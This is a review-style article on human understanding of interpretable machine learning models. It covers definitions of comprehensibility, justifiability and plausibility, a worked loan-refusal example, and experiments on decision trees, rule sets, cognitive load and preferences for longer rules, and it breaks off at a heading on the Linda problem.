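# Human comprehension of machine learning models: whether interpretability is more than readable form, and how to measure it

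## What does it mean to understand a machine learning model?

A machine learning model is a procedure that turns a description of a case into an output. A computer derives the procedure from past examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Researchers call each item in the description an input feature and the output a prediction, even when it isn't about the future, as when a model sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. A bank's model might use an applicant's age, income and account balance as features to score how likely she is to repay. Some models are a handful of if-then rules. Others are neural networks, and Molnar (2025) points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook, that a single prediction from one can take millions of multiplications, far more than anyone can follow.

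*Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) collects the usual reasons for wanting people to understand machine learning models. Doctors need to see the reasoning behind a diagnosis before they accept it, particularly if it surprises them. Experts can find a model's faults only if they can read it. Some countries require lenders to give clear reasons for refusing credit. A model that people can understand is called interpretable, but the term has no agreed definition. *Interpretability*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, gives two: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person can meet either definition without meeting the other. A clerk who has watched a bank's model for a year may predict its refusals well without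 being able to name the feature behind them. An applicant who knows she was refused because her balance was too low may still be unable to predict the model's decision about her neighbour.

Many researchers have avoided the difficulty by looking at the model's form instead. In their position paper *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019; journal version 2020), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim describe the conventional wisdom that rules are more interpretable than other models, and short rules more interpretable than long ones. They object that this view covers only one aspect of interpretability, readability.

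### One refusal, four explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and fails to get a loan. They leave the bank's model open. Suppose it is about as simple as a model can be. The average applicant is 40 years old, earns $60,000, has $16,000 in the account and scores 0.60. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50. For an applicant aged A, with an income of I thousand dollars and a balance of B thousand,

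score = 0.60 + 0.02 × (B − 16) + 0.005 × (I − 60) + 0.00125 × (A − 40).

Hers comes to 0.60 − 0.24 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.30, and the bank turns her down. (The formula is made up, but it fits the original example, in which the applicant is advised to raise her balance to $14,000.) The bank could explain the refusal in any of four ways.

| Form | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Rule | The bank refuses anyone who has less than $6,000 in the account and earns less than $70,000. |
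| Feature weights | The average score is 0.60. Your balance took off 0.24, your income 0.05 and your age 0.01. |
| Similar past case | A 34-year-old with an income of $48,000 and a balance of $5,000 also received a refusal. |
| Counterfactual | With $14,000 in the account, you would have received the loan. |

All four explanations are true of this model (the rule only for applicants up to the age of 80), but the applicant can learn quite different things from each. From the rule, she might conclude that $6,000 would be enough, when she would score only 0.34 with that amount. From the weights, which researchers call a feature attribution, she can see that the balance accounts for most of the reduction in her score, but not how much more she needs. With the past case, she has to work out for herself which resemblance mattered. The counterfactual gives her a target, but she would not learn from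 it that an income of $90,000 would have worked just as well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed explanations of this kind for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recognized this last problem and thought that several different counterfactuals would often help more than the single nearest one.

Readers also fill in what an explanation omits. Günther and colleagues list three assumptions the applicant may make: that saving more than the required amount would also succeed, that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns a little more, and that people similar to her would need a similar change. The first two hold for the formula above because each feature pushes the score in only one direction. The third fails, since someone of her age with $45,000 in income and $3,000 in the bank who saved another $10,000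 would reach 0.455 and be refused again. With a more complicated model all three may fail, and the applicant cannot tell which kind of model the bank uses. An explanation can therefore have perfect faithfulness, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does, and still mislead the reader. *See What I Mean?* (2025) similarly distinguishes understandability, a property of the explanation, from understanding, which occurs in the reader when perception, comprehension and interpretation all succeed.

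When a model is too complex to write out on one line, a second program has to produce the explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) produced all four forms of explanation for a random forest that had accepted or rejected loan requests. The forest was made of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the features. For the rules they used Anchors, which looks for conditions that fix the prediction almost regardless of the other features, and they required each rule to match the model's output at least 95% of the time. For the weights they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a formula for fair shares. Molnar notes that for a model as simple as the bank's above, the same calculation reduces to multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the average.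 For similar cases, Cau and Spano took the three past requests closest to the new one, with every feature measured on a common scale. For counterfactuals they used a program that generates several distinct altered versions of the request, each with the opposite outcome.

These are mostly explanations of one prediction, which Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, call local. They call an explanation global if it describes the behaviour of the entire model. In their example of a bank, three people need different explanations. A loan officer checking an approval can look at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A refused applicant wants to know which factors he could change. An executive cares little about either case and wants to know whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. A surrogate, which is a second, simpler model that approximates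 the first, may be enough for the executive. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that a whole set of rules is a global model, while the one rule that applies to a given person can serve as a local explanation. Understanding the whole set is much harder than reading that one rule, and Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, if any.

### Three aspects of interpretability

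Fürnkranz and colleagues divide interpretability into three aspects, so a model that readers can follow may still lack something they want from it. The syntactic aspect is the ability to understand what the model contains, as one understands a textbook definition. The epistemic aspect is the model's agreement with existing knowledge of the subject. In their example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply but conflicts with what people know about weather. The pragmatic aspect is whether the model serves its purpose. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be roughly the same as today's is easy to apply and agrees well enough with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

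Each aspect has a definition that compares two models rather than setting a standard that a single model could meet.

- *Comprehensibility.* One model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from that task.
- *Justifiability.* One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes.
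- *Plausibility.* One model is more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it, in the dictionary sense of finding it satisfactory or right.

In the first of these, a mistake is best read as a departure from what the model prescribes rather than from the truth, because otherwise the odd-and-even rule could not count as comprehensible. The definition does not mention length. An earlier version of the scheme, in Kliegr's doctoral thesis *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-based Machine Learning Models* (2017), used "syntactic comprehensibility" for the size of the model, which rule-learning programs try to optimise. When the definition uses errors instead of size, the claim that short models are easier to understand is no longer true by definition and has to be tested. The term "syntactic comprehensibility" is still useful for this narrow sense, since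 "comprehensible" ordinarily means much more than that people can apply the model correctly.

Justifiability is an older idea, which Fürnkranz and colleagues adapted from Martens and Baesens. A typical justifiability constraint in lending is that a higher income must never lower an applicant's score. A model must satisfy hard constraints, while satisfying soft ones is only preferable. Measuring justifiability therefore requires a list of what the reader already believes. Plausibility requires no such list, but researchers can measure it only by asking people, and Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that it is inherently subjective.

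Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with rules that a program had learned about the quality of living in cities. Users gave high ratings to the rules that quality is high where many events take place, that it is high in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and that it is low in African capitals. They gave low ratings to rules such as one that predicts high quality for a city with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Fürnkranz and colleagues regard all these rules as comprehensible and also as justifiable, since it is reasonable to assume a link between, for example, the number of records made in a city and its quality of living. On that view, the ratings must reflect something further. The example supports this less well than it seems to, because the judgement that the odd rules agree with prior knowledge is the researchers' own,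 and a user who sees no reason why airlines should matter may be rejecting the rule on those grounds. The unpopular rules also have two conditions each and the popular ones only one, which could affect the ratings, although Fürnkranz and colleagues examined the effect of length separately in crowdsourcing experiments. People may also accept a rule, such as the one about African capitals, because it repeats what they already believe.

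The three authors treat each aspect as a prerequisite for the next. Comprehensibility comes before justifiability because nobody can check a model against existing knowledge without first understanding its content. Justifiability comes before plausibility because a model that contradicts what the user knows will have little value for her. This order seems right for a careful reader, but the definitions do not require it. A person can accept an explanation that she could not apply to a single new case, and by the third definition that acceptance still counts towards plausibility.

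Fürnkranz and colleagues classify plausibility inconsistently. Their passage on justifiability places it under the epistemic aspect, beside trustworthiness and credibility, but a page later they introduce it as a pragmatic aspect and define it by acceptance. This is most likely a slip, since the earlier passage makes sense if "plausibility" is read as "justifiability". But the boundary between the two aspects had also moved since Kliegr's thesis, where pragmatic comprehension meant relating a whole hypothesis to what one already believed, and plausibility was the result. The paper's later definition, which relies on acceptance, belongs under the pragmatic aspect.

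In 2016, Bibal and Frénay sorted much the same terms but set different limits on what counts as interpretability. They treat understandability and comprehensibility as synonyms of interpretability. They treat usability, acceptability, interestingness and justifiability as separate problems that depend on interpretability, because it has to be measured before they can be. Their example, from Freitas, is a three-node decision tree that doctors can read at a glance but may still reject as too crude for medicine. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016), a one-page summary of the survey, calls interpretability the "more fundamental" notion. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt nearly the same groups but count all three as aspects of interpretability itself.

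Both sides agree that people can understand a model and reject it, and that acceptance ought to rest on understanding, so much of this is a disagreement about a word. It matters for what an experimenter may claim. If people make fewer errors with model A than with model B, Bibal and Frénay could call A more interpretable and stop there. On the wider usage she has measured one aspect of three, and A might still be the model that nobody believes. (Whether a definition should refer to a particular reader at all is a separate dispute.)

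### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from experiments in which people see different models or explanations and then answer questions. Random assignment means that chance decides who sees what, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. Some comparisons are between people, with each participant seeing one version, and others are within people, with each participant seeing several versions and being compared with herself. Cau and Spano used both kinds, giving each of their 288 participants only one kind of assistance but having everyone judge both loan requests the model got right and requests it got wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and they use a stricter threshold when they run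 several tests, because each test is another chance of a false positive. For one group of their hypotheses, Cau and Spano divided 0.05 by five and required p below 0.01. A small p-value does not mean that a difference is large, because with enough participants even a trivial difference will reach significance. Researchers measure how large a difference is with an effect size such as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. At a d of 0.5, the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

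## What makes a model hard for people to follow?

Most programs that learn rules or trees treat size as a stand-in for clarity. They count the conditions in a set of rules, or the leaves of a tree (the end points where it gives an answer), and favour the candidate with fewer. But under the error-based definition that Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed, only experiments with people can show whether the count is any good. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, suspected that it was too crude and that programs guided by it would oversimplify. Experiments support the assumption up to a point. Bigger models usually do slow people down, though some additions cost a reader far more than others, and a large model is no great obstacle to someone who needs only a small part of it. (People also sometimes prefer the longer of two rules, which is a separate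 matter from how well they can apply it.)

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, tested four ways of writing out a model. With a binary decision tree, the reader answers a series of yes-or-no questions. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, so that each case fits exactly one entry. A propositional rule tests features one at a time, like the bank's rule about balances under $6,000 and incomes under $70,000. An oblique rule tests a weighted sum of several features, as the bank's formula did. The participants were business students who had never used these formats. They used credit-scoring models to classify cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers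 recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence.

The students did significantly better with decision tables than with the other formats on all three measures, and they also voted the tables the easiest to use. As expected, with larger models they gave fewer correct answers, took longer and were less confident, according to the summary by Piltaver and colleagues. Logical questions, such as checking a statement against the model, were considerably harder than classifying a new case.

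Tables do not always work best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reviews an experiment by Subramanian and colleagues (1992) in which people simulated investment strategies better with a tree than with a table, and another experiment in which structured if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when people had to pick out specific conditions. The best format may depend on the task, though Huysmans and colleagues found only limited support for that idea. Differences in the experiments' participants and materials may also explain the conflicting results.

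Rule lists can be harder to follow than rule sets because each rule after the first begins with "else", so it applies only if none of the rules above it do. The rules in a rule set stand alone, so the reader can scan for one whose conditions match. *Visualizing Rule Sets* reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) found people interpreted sets faster and more accurately than lists. A list and a set can have the same number of rules and conditions, so counting them would not reveal this difference.

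Comparisons between whole learning methods are harder to interpret. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who had to answer a screening question about rules before they could begin. Each student then read a model learned from credit-card data and used it to predict two cases. Students using the paper's own method, MARS, took less than half as long as those using CBA or Ripper, two other rule learners. The researchers credit both the method's preference for small models and its notation, which combines several conditions in one rule, but the survey can't show how much each contributed. Students using a fourth method, BRS, were nearly as fast as those using MARS and just as accurate.

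### Depth matters more than size

To separate such influences, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, changed one property of a tree at a time. Their trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves, and sorted animals into seven classes, including mammals, fish and insects, by features such as whether an animal lays eggs or has a backbone. They chose this subject because it requires only elementary biology. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all 98 questions. These were 26 students who had taken at least an introductory data mining course, 19 experts with doctorates in the field and 7 other IT specialists. None were fully lay users. The researchers did not pay respondents, but after each task they showed them how they compared with the best, the average and the worst. They learned in later interviews that this feedback had turned the survey into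 a competition.

Four tasks tested how well people could use the trees.

| Task | What the respondent had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Use the tree to assign an animal to a class | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the tree to choose a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
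| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Respondents almost always classified an animal correctly, but they answered about one in eight questions incorrectly when asked what would have to change for the tree to classify it differently. An experimenter who had used only the classification task would have concluded that people had almost no trouble with these trees.

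People were slowed most by the depth of the question, or how many steps down the tree they had to go to answer it. A tree might identify a mammal at once by checking whether the animal gives milk, but need four more checks to separate an amphibian from a reptile. In the classify task, the researchers made 18 comparisons between questions of different depth while keeping the number of leaves and branches the same. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less reliably, and not when they could answer the question near the top of the tree. Some of the added time in the explain task was probably spent clicking, since respondents had to click once for each step. Deeper questions also led to more wrong answers in every task except the easiest, but the increase was not significant.

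Respondents also took longer, made more mistakes and rated the question as harder when they had to check a negated statement. Negation had a larger effect than extra depth, leaves or branches.

Respondents also rated 11 whole trees from very easy to very difficult to comprehend. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the tree's depth. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two quantities rose together in a perfectly straight line.) The difference between the tasks can explain the apparent contradiction with the results on speed. A person has to look at the whole tree to rate it, but follows only a single path to classify an animal.

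Piltaver and colleagues proposed two measures that take account of paths. The simpler one adds up the depths of the leaves, each multiplied by a weight:

c₁ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where d is the number of steps down to a leaf and w is the weight someone chooses for it. Suppose that one tree has four leaves, all at depth 2, and that another has leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. If every weight is 1, the first tree scores 8 and the second 9, so the first looks easier. But suppose that 70% of cases end at the second tree's shallowest leaf and 10% at each of the others. With these shares as weights, the second tree scores 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5 and the first scores 2. The weighted score is simply the average number of steps a reader takes to classify a case, and on this count the lopsided tree is easier.

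The second measure also accounts for the number of branches the reader has to choose between at each step. Neither measure predicted the ratings better than the leaf count did. Without weights, the first measure had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings and the second 0.90, which rose to 0.94 when the researchers weighted leaves by their share of cases. Response times might have been a fairer test, since the measures reflect the effort of answering particular questions, but the researchers compared the measures only with the ratings.

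Appearance influenced people's opinions as much as size did. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents favoured a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92 on average. They favoured a coloured diagram over a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.54. The researchers acknowledge that the diagrams had an unfair advantage, because respondents had been using that style throughout the survey. Even so, leaf count could not predict the preferences for diagrams and meaningful names, because both versions had the same leaves.

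Fürnkranz and colleagues cite the survey as showing a clear relationship between complexity and interpretability in decision trees. The ratings and most of the response times support this. But correctness, on which their own definition of comprehensibility depends, hardly changed with the structure of the tree. All the trees were small, however, and their readers were well trained, so errors may have had little room to increase.

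### Recipes and medicines for aliens

People can answer questions about a familiar subject partly from memory, as when they already know that birds have feathers. To prevent this, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked about imaginary aliens. They told participants that a machine learning system had studied what each alien liked to eat in various situations, or which medicines suited its symptoms. Participants only had to verify whether a recommendation agreed with the system's rules. Every question concerned a different alien, so nothing a participant learned from one would help with the next. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two further tasks in a larger version of the study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Because nobody has prior beliefs about an alien's diet, justifiability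 and plausibility hardly affect the answers, and the experiments come close to measuring syntactic comprehensibility alone.

The explanations were sets of rules. One rule, for example, meant that an alien wanted dairy or vegetables if it was calm, or if it was grumpy on a rainy day. A dictionary on the same screen listed which foods counted as dairy, vegetables and so on. The researchers wrote the rules by hand in the style of a learning program's output, which let them change one property while holding others constant. Participants answered three kinds of question:

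- In the simulation task, they read the rules and some facts about the alien, then chose a food or medicine that the system would recommend.
- In the verification task, they saw a recommendation and said whether it agreed with the rules.
- In the counterfactual task, they also saw a change to one of the facts and said whether the recommendation would go from suitable to unsuitable or the reverse.

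Lage and colleagues ran three experiments with recipes and three with medicines. The first in each set varied the length of the explanation (2, 5 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). The second varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), which are groups of conditions that can recur as a unit throughout the rules. In half of the questions, each chunk was named on its own line, and the other rules used that name. In the other half, the rules spelled out the conditions each time. The third experiment varied how often the same conditions appeared, from 2 to 5 times.

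The team recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 150 to each experiment. Participants had two chances to answer three practice questions without a mistake. The team excluded those who failed both times, along with six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question, which left 367, or about two in five. The researchers wanted to remove people who were rushing for the money, but these exclusions would also have removed people who were trying hard and found the task difficult. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules reasonably well.

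The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after the researchers corrected for running 66 tests, which required a p-value below about 0.0008.

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.17* | +1.01 |
| One more term in each output | +2.35* | +1.57 |
| One more chunk | +6.04* | +5.88* |
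| Chunks spelled out instead of named | −13.0* | −7.93* |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.90 | +0.88 |

According to the p-values in the paper's table, length had a significant effect only with medicines, although the paper's text says the effect was with recipes. This discrepancy matters little because the estimates for both subjects are close to a second per line.

Suppose a designer can expand an explanation by adding either five lines or one new chunk. With medicines, the five lines would add 5.85 seconds (5 × 1.17) to a reader's time and the chunk 6.04 seconds. With recipes, the lines would add 5.05 seconds and the chunk 5.88. One new chunk therefore slows a reader about as much as five or six lines, so a program that only counted lines would greatly underestimate the chunk's effect.

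The comparison is rougher than the arithmetic suggests, because the two figures come from different groups of people and the calculation assumes that the tenth line adds as much time as the third. More importantly, the researchers designed the questions about chunks so that nobody could answer without using every chunk. Someone reading a longer set of rules can skip a line after seeing that its conditions don't match. A chunk that the reader didn't need might add little more time than an ordinary line. Similarly, people using Piltaver and colleagues' trees lost the most time on the steps they had to work through.

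People were about 13 seconds faster with medicines and 8 seconds faster with recipes when the rules spelled out the conditions instead of using names for them. The researchers had expected names to help, since a name makes the other rules shorter. Narayanan and colleagues had already noticed that people coped better with one complicated line than with several simple ones that built on each other. With a named chunk, readers have to check one line to see whether the name applies, remember the result, and use it in another line. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines may also have made the explanation harder to scan, in which case highlighting the relevant terms might have removed the disadvantage.

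Repetition had no significant effect, although designers of rule-learning programs had worked to avoid overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about length and new concepts. That advice may be right, but this result supports it less than it appears to. One more repetition added an estimated 1.90 and 0.88 seconds, about as much as one more line. The effect was not significant because the estimates were imprecise, so the data are also compatible with an increase of a few seconds.

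None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and the careful ones probably spent extra time on difficult explanations rather than make mistakes. Accuracy fell sharply in pilot studies with time limits. The practice questions had also excluded many people who were likely to make errors. In other experiments, size did affect accuracy. Huysmans and colleagues found more errors with larger models, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) found in experiments on housing prices that people simulated a model less accurately when its explanation was longer.

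The kind of question made more difference than most changes to the explanation. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took longer than simulation questions, by 21 seconds with medicines and 13.7 seconds with recipes. By the estimates above, going from 2 lines to 10 would add 8 or 9 seconds. People also made more mistakes on counterfactual questions. Their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter of those for simulation questions with medicines, and less than a fifth with recipes. Lage and colleagues think that people answer a counterfactual question by first simulating the model and then reasoning further. If so, a refused applicant may find a model easy to apply but still struggle to work out what she could change to be accepted.

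### Cognitive load

Psychologists explain delays like these by the limits of working memory, which holds the information people are using at the moment. George Miller argued in 1956 that it has room for about seven items, but that one item can be a whole group. Someone who recognises the initials of three American agencies can remember the letters CIAFBINSA as three items instead of nine. This grouping depends on already knowing the initials, which may be another reason why names did not help with the aliens. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing, so the reader has to learn the concept and ignore the word's normal meaning. Lage and colleagues mention an experiment by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made simulation faster.

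A task's cognitive load is the demand it makes on working memory. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, divides this load into three parts. Piltaver and colleagues apply them to models. Intrinsic load comes from the subject itself, such as how complicated the differences between the animals are, so changing the presentation cannot remove it. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as an awkward layout. Germane load is the effort of organising what one is learning into a mental structure.

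The distinction works well for a teacher with a fixed lesson, but it is harder to apply to the size of a model. Redrawing a ten-leaf tree in a clearer layout reduces extraneous load, and the tree still gives the same answers. Cutting it to four leaves also makes it easier to read, but only by merging cases that the original separated. The result is a different model, which may be less accurate. Less effort is also not always better. A person who spends 30 seconds on an explanation instead of 15 may be struggling with the layout, or may be learning something about the model's behavior that will help with the next case.

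Researchers have several ways of estimating load, and none of them can reliably separate the three parts.

Response time is the easiest measure to collect, and both Piltaver's and Lage's teams relied on it. In the trees survey, it correlated closely with people's ratings of difficulty. But people can take a long time because they are confused, checking carefully or slow with the mouse, and they can answer quickly by guessing. Lage and colleagues dealt with guessing by counting only the times for correct answers, but the hardest questions then contribute the fewest times, and those come from the people who managed best.

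Giving participants a second task while they read an explanation indicates more directly how much capacity they have left. For example, a participant might press a key whenever she hears a tone. If she responds more slowly with one explanation than with another, the first is presumably taking up more of her working memory. But the tones interrupt the reading they are supposed to help measure. Participants also decide how to divide their attention, so someone who ignores the tones to concentrate on the explanation will seem overloaded even if she isn't.

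Questionnaires are much easier to administer. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers then average the ratings, sometimes giving more weight to the scales a participant considers most important. Physical demand has little to do with reading a rule. People usually give the ratings after finishing the task, so researchers can't tell from them which line caused trouble, and two people may mean different things by the same number. Payment can also influence the ratings. Lage and colleagues found that people's ratings of difficulty largely followed their response times, but pointed out that people on Mechanical Turk earn less per hour when a task takes them longer.

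Physical measures of mental effort don't depend on anyone's opinion. Pupils widen with effort, and an eye tracker can record the change from moment to moment. But pupils also respond to light and excitement, so a bright chart and a dark block of text could produce different readings even if both were equally demanding. Electrodes on the scalp can record patterns of electrical activity that tend to change as working memory fills up. These patterns also change with tiredness and attention, blinks and muscle movements disturb the signal, and the equipment limits most studies to small groups in a laboratory.

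### Trading load against accuracy

All of these measures require people to read a finished explanation. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) wanted an estimate of load that a program could calculate while still building the model. They worked with generalized additive models, in which each feature has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves' heights. The bank's formula is a simple case in which every curve is a straight line. In a more flexible version, the curve for the account balance might climb steeply at first and then level off. To understand a prediction, the reader finds the applicant's position on each chart, reads off the curve's height and adds up the heights.

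Abdul and colleagues first counted what they call visual cognitive chunks. They drew on research suggesting that people read a line on a graph piece by piece, easily grasping a straight line as one piece but splitting a line that bends into several. They estimated the load of a whole explanation by adding up the pieces on all its charts. These chunks are parts of a drawing, whereas those in the experiments with aliens were groups of conditions. The researchers then tested their count in a study that related the number of chunks to the time participants needed to read the charts.

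In the third step, the program uses the count to choose a model. It can leave a feature out, give it a straight line or give it a curve, and it searches for combinations that reduce the load on readers with little loss of accuracy. In an invented example, the bank's model has 3 chunks for balance, 1 for income and 3 for age, 7 in total. Replacing the curve for age with a straight line would lower the model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and replacing the curve for balance would lower it by 3. Either change removes two chunks, so a designer with a limit of 5 chunks would replace the curve for age. Repeating this for different limits produces a range of models, from which the designer can choose the most accurate one that readers can manage, or the simplest one that is accurate enough.

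Abdul and colleagues examined the trade-off between load and accuracy in simulations on four data sets, then tested their models with users. Compared with alternatives that included sparse linear models, which use only a few straight lines, their models reduced load without losing accuracy or gained accuracy without adding load. Their estimate of load is more careful than a count of features, which would rate a model with three straight lines and a model with three wavy curves as equally simple. But it depends only on the shapes of the lines, so it would assign the same load to a doctor and a lay user reading the same curve. A doctor who knows why a risk is high in infancy, falls in childhood and rises again in old age may take in the curve at a glance, while a lay user has to read it piece by piece.

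## Why do people sometimes find longer rules more convincing?

Extra conditions make a rule slower to read, but they can also make it more believable. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected this after comparing short and long rules that programs had learned from the same data. The long rules covered about as many cases as the short ones and seemed more convincing to them. In five crowdsourcing experiments published in 2020, they found that people preferred longer rules in two of four subject areas. They also looked for the cause in psychology, where the evidence is much less settled.

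### Two ways to describe an elephant

"An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is a discriminative rule. It separates elephants from all other animals by a single property, but would teach little to someone who had never seen an elephant. A characteristic rule starts with the class and lists its properties, as in "an elephant is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk." Ryszard Michalski, who drew this distinction in 1983, was most interested in the shortest discriminative rules and the most complete characteristic rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a company profiling its customers, which might want to know everything a group has in common, not only the one or two features that set it apart.

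Learning programs tend to produce discriminative rules because of the way they search. A program typically starts with a rule that covers every case and adds one condition at a time. Most programs favour the condition that quickly excludes cases outside the class. For poisonous mushrooms, a foul smell does this at once. Stecher and colleagues (2014) made a program pay more attention to keeping members of the class. A condition chosen in this way may let in many outsiders, so the program has to add further conditions to remove them. On a standard data set of 8,124 mushrooms, the two methods began with these rules:

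- *Short:* if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous.
- *Long:* if the veil is white, the gills are close together, there are no bruises, there is one ring and the stalk is silky above the ring, the mushroom is poisonous.

The short rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the long one 2,192, and neither covers any edible ones. Adding a condition to a rule can never increase the number of cases it covers, but the long rule is not an extension of the short one. The two share no conditions, and the five properties in the long rule occur together in a large group of poisonous mushrooms. To cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, the usual method needed 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, while the other method needed 7 rules with 35 conditions, so which list is shorter depends on whether we count rules or conditions.

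The long rule resembles a characteristic rule in Michalski's sense in that it describes a group by several properties its members share. It is not fully characteristic, because many poisonous mushrooms lack some of those properties. Fürnkranz and colleagues found such rules more convincing because the short ones often relied on a single criterion, such as smell. Not everyone would agree, since a foul smell is enough reason for most people to avoid a mushroom.

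### Choosing between two rules

The experiments used pairs of rules that predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, a city's quality of living, a country's rate of traffic accidents, or whether a film is rated well. The researchers chose these subjects because people could understand a rule about them but could not reliably judge whether it was true. For instance, one rule predicted a low risk of accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006. The two rules in a pair usually differed in length but covered a similar number of cases, so participants had to rely on common sense.

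The team recruited people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace similar to Mechanical Turk, and paid them seven cents per judgment. Applicants first had to pass a quiz. Some questions showed two rules with the same conditions in a different order, which gave no reason to prefer either. In the main task, participants saw dictionary definitions of "plausible" and rated each pair of rules on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The instructions said they did not need to check whether the rules were correct.

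In Experiment 1, 258 participants made 1,002 judgments about 158 pairs. Anyone who worked on two subjects is counted twice. The researchers measured the relation between length and preference with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. This suits a rating scale because nobody knows whether the step from "no preference" to "weak" is as large as the step from "weak" to "strong".

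Their main measure was Kendall's τ (tau). To calculate it, take any two judgments. For each one, note how many more conditions rule 1 had than rule 2 and how strongly the participant favoured rule 1. The judgments agree if the one with the larger difference in length also shows the stronger preference for rule 1, and disagree if it shows the weaker preference. After repeating this for every possible pair of judgments, and leaving ties aside,

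τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements).

τ is 1 if longer rules always receive the stronger preference, −1 if shorter rules always do, and 0 if there is no relation. A τ of 0.20 means that 60 comparisons in 100 agree and 40 disagree. At 0.37, about 68 agree and 32 disagree.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Participants | Judgments | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 84 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
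| Cities | 36 | 41 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic | 80 | 93 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Films | 32 | 40 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |

Participants preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, but length made no detectable difference for traffic and films. Based on ranges calculated from the p-values, the data are compatible with a τ between roughly −0.03 and 0.13 for traffic and between −0.11 and 0.09 for films, so a strong preference for short rules is unlikely in either subject.

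The largest correlation comes from the mushroom data, which had the fewest rules, with only ten pairs and 25 judgments on each. The researchers calculated the p-value as if all 250 judgments were independent, although many came from the same people and all concerned the same ten pairs, so it is probably too small. Something peculiar to a few of the pairs could also look like an effect of length. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom smelling of anise is edible. Participants who chose the four-condition alternative may have done so because the smell of anise seemed a strange reason to consider a mushroom edible.

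### Linda and the meaning of "and"

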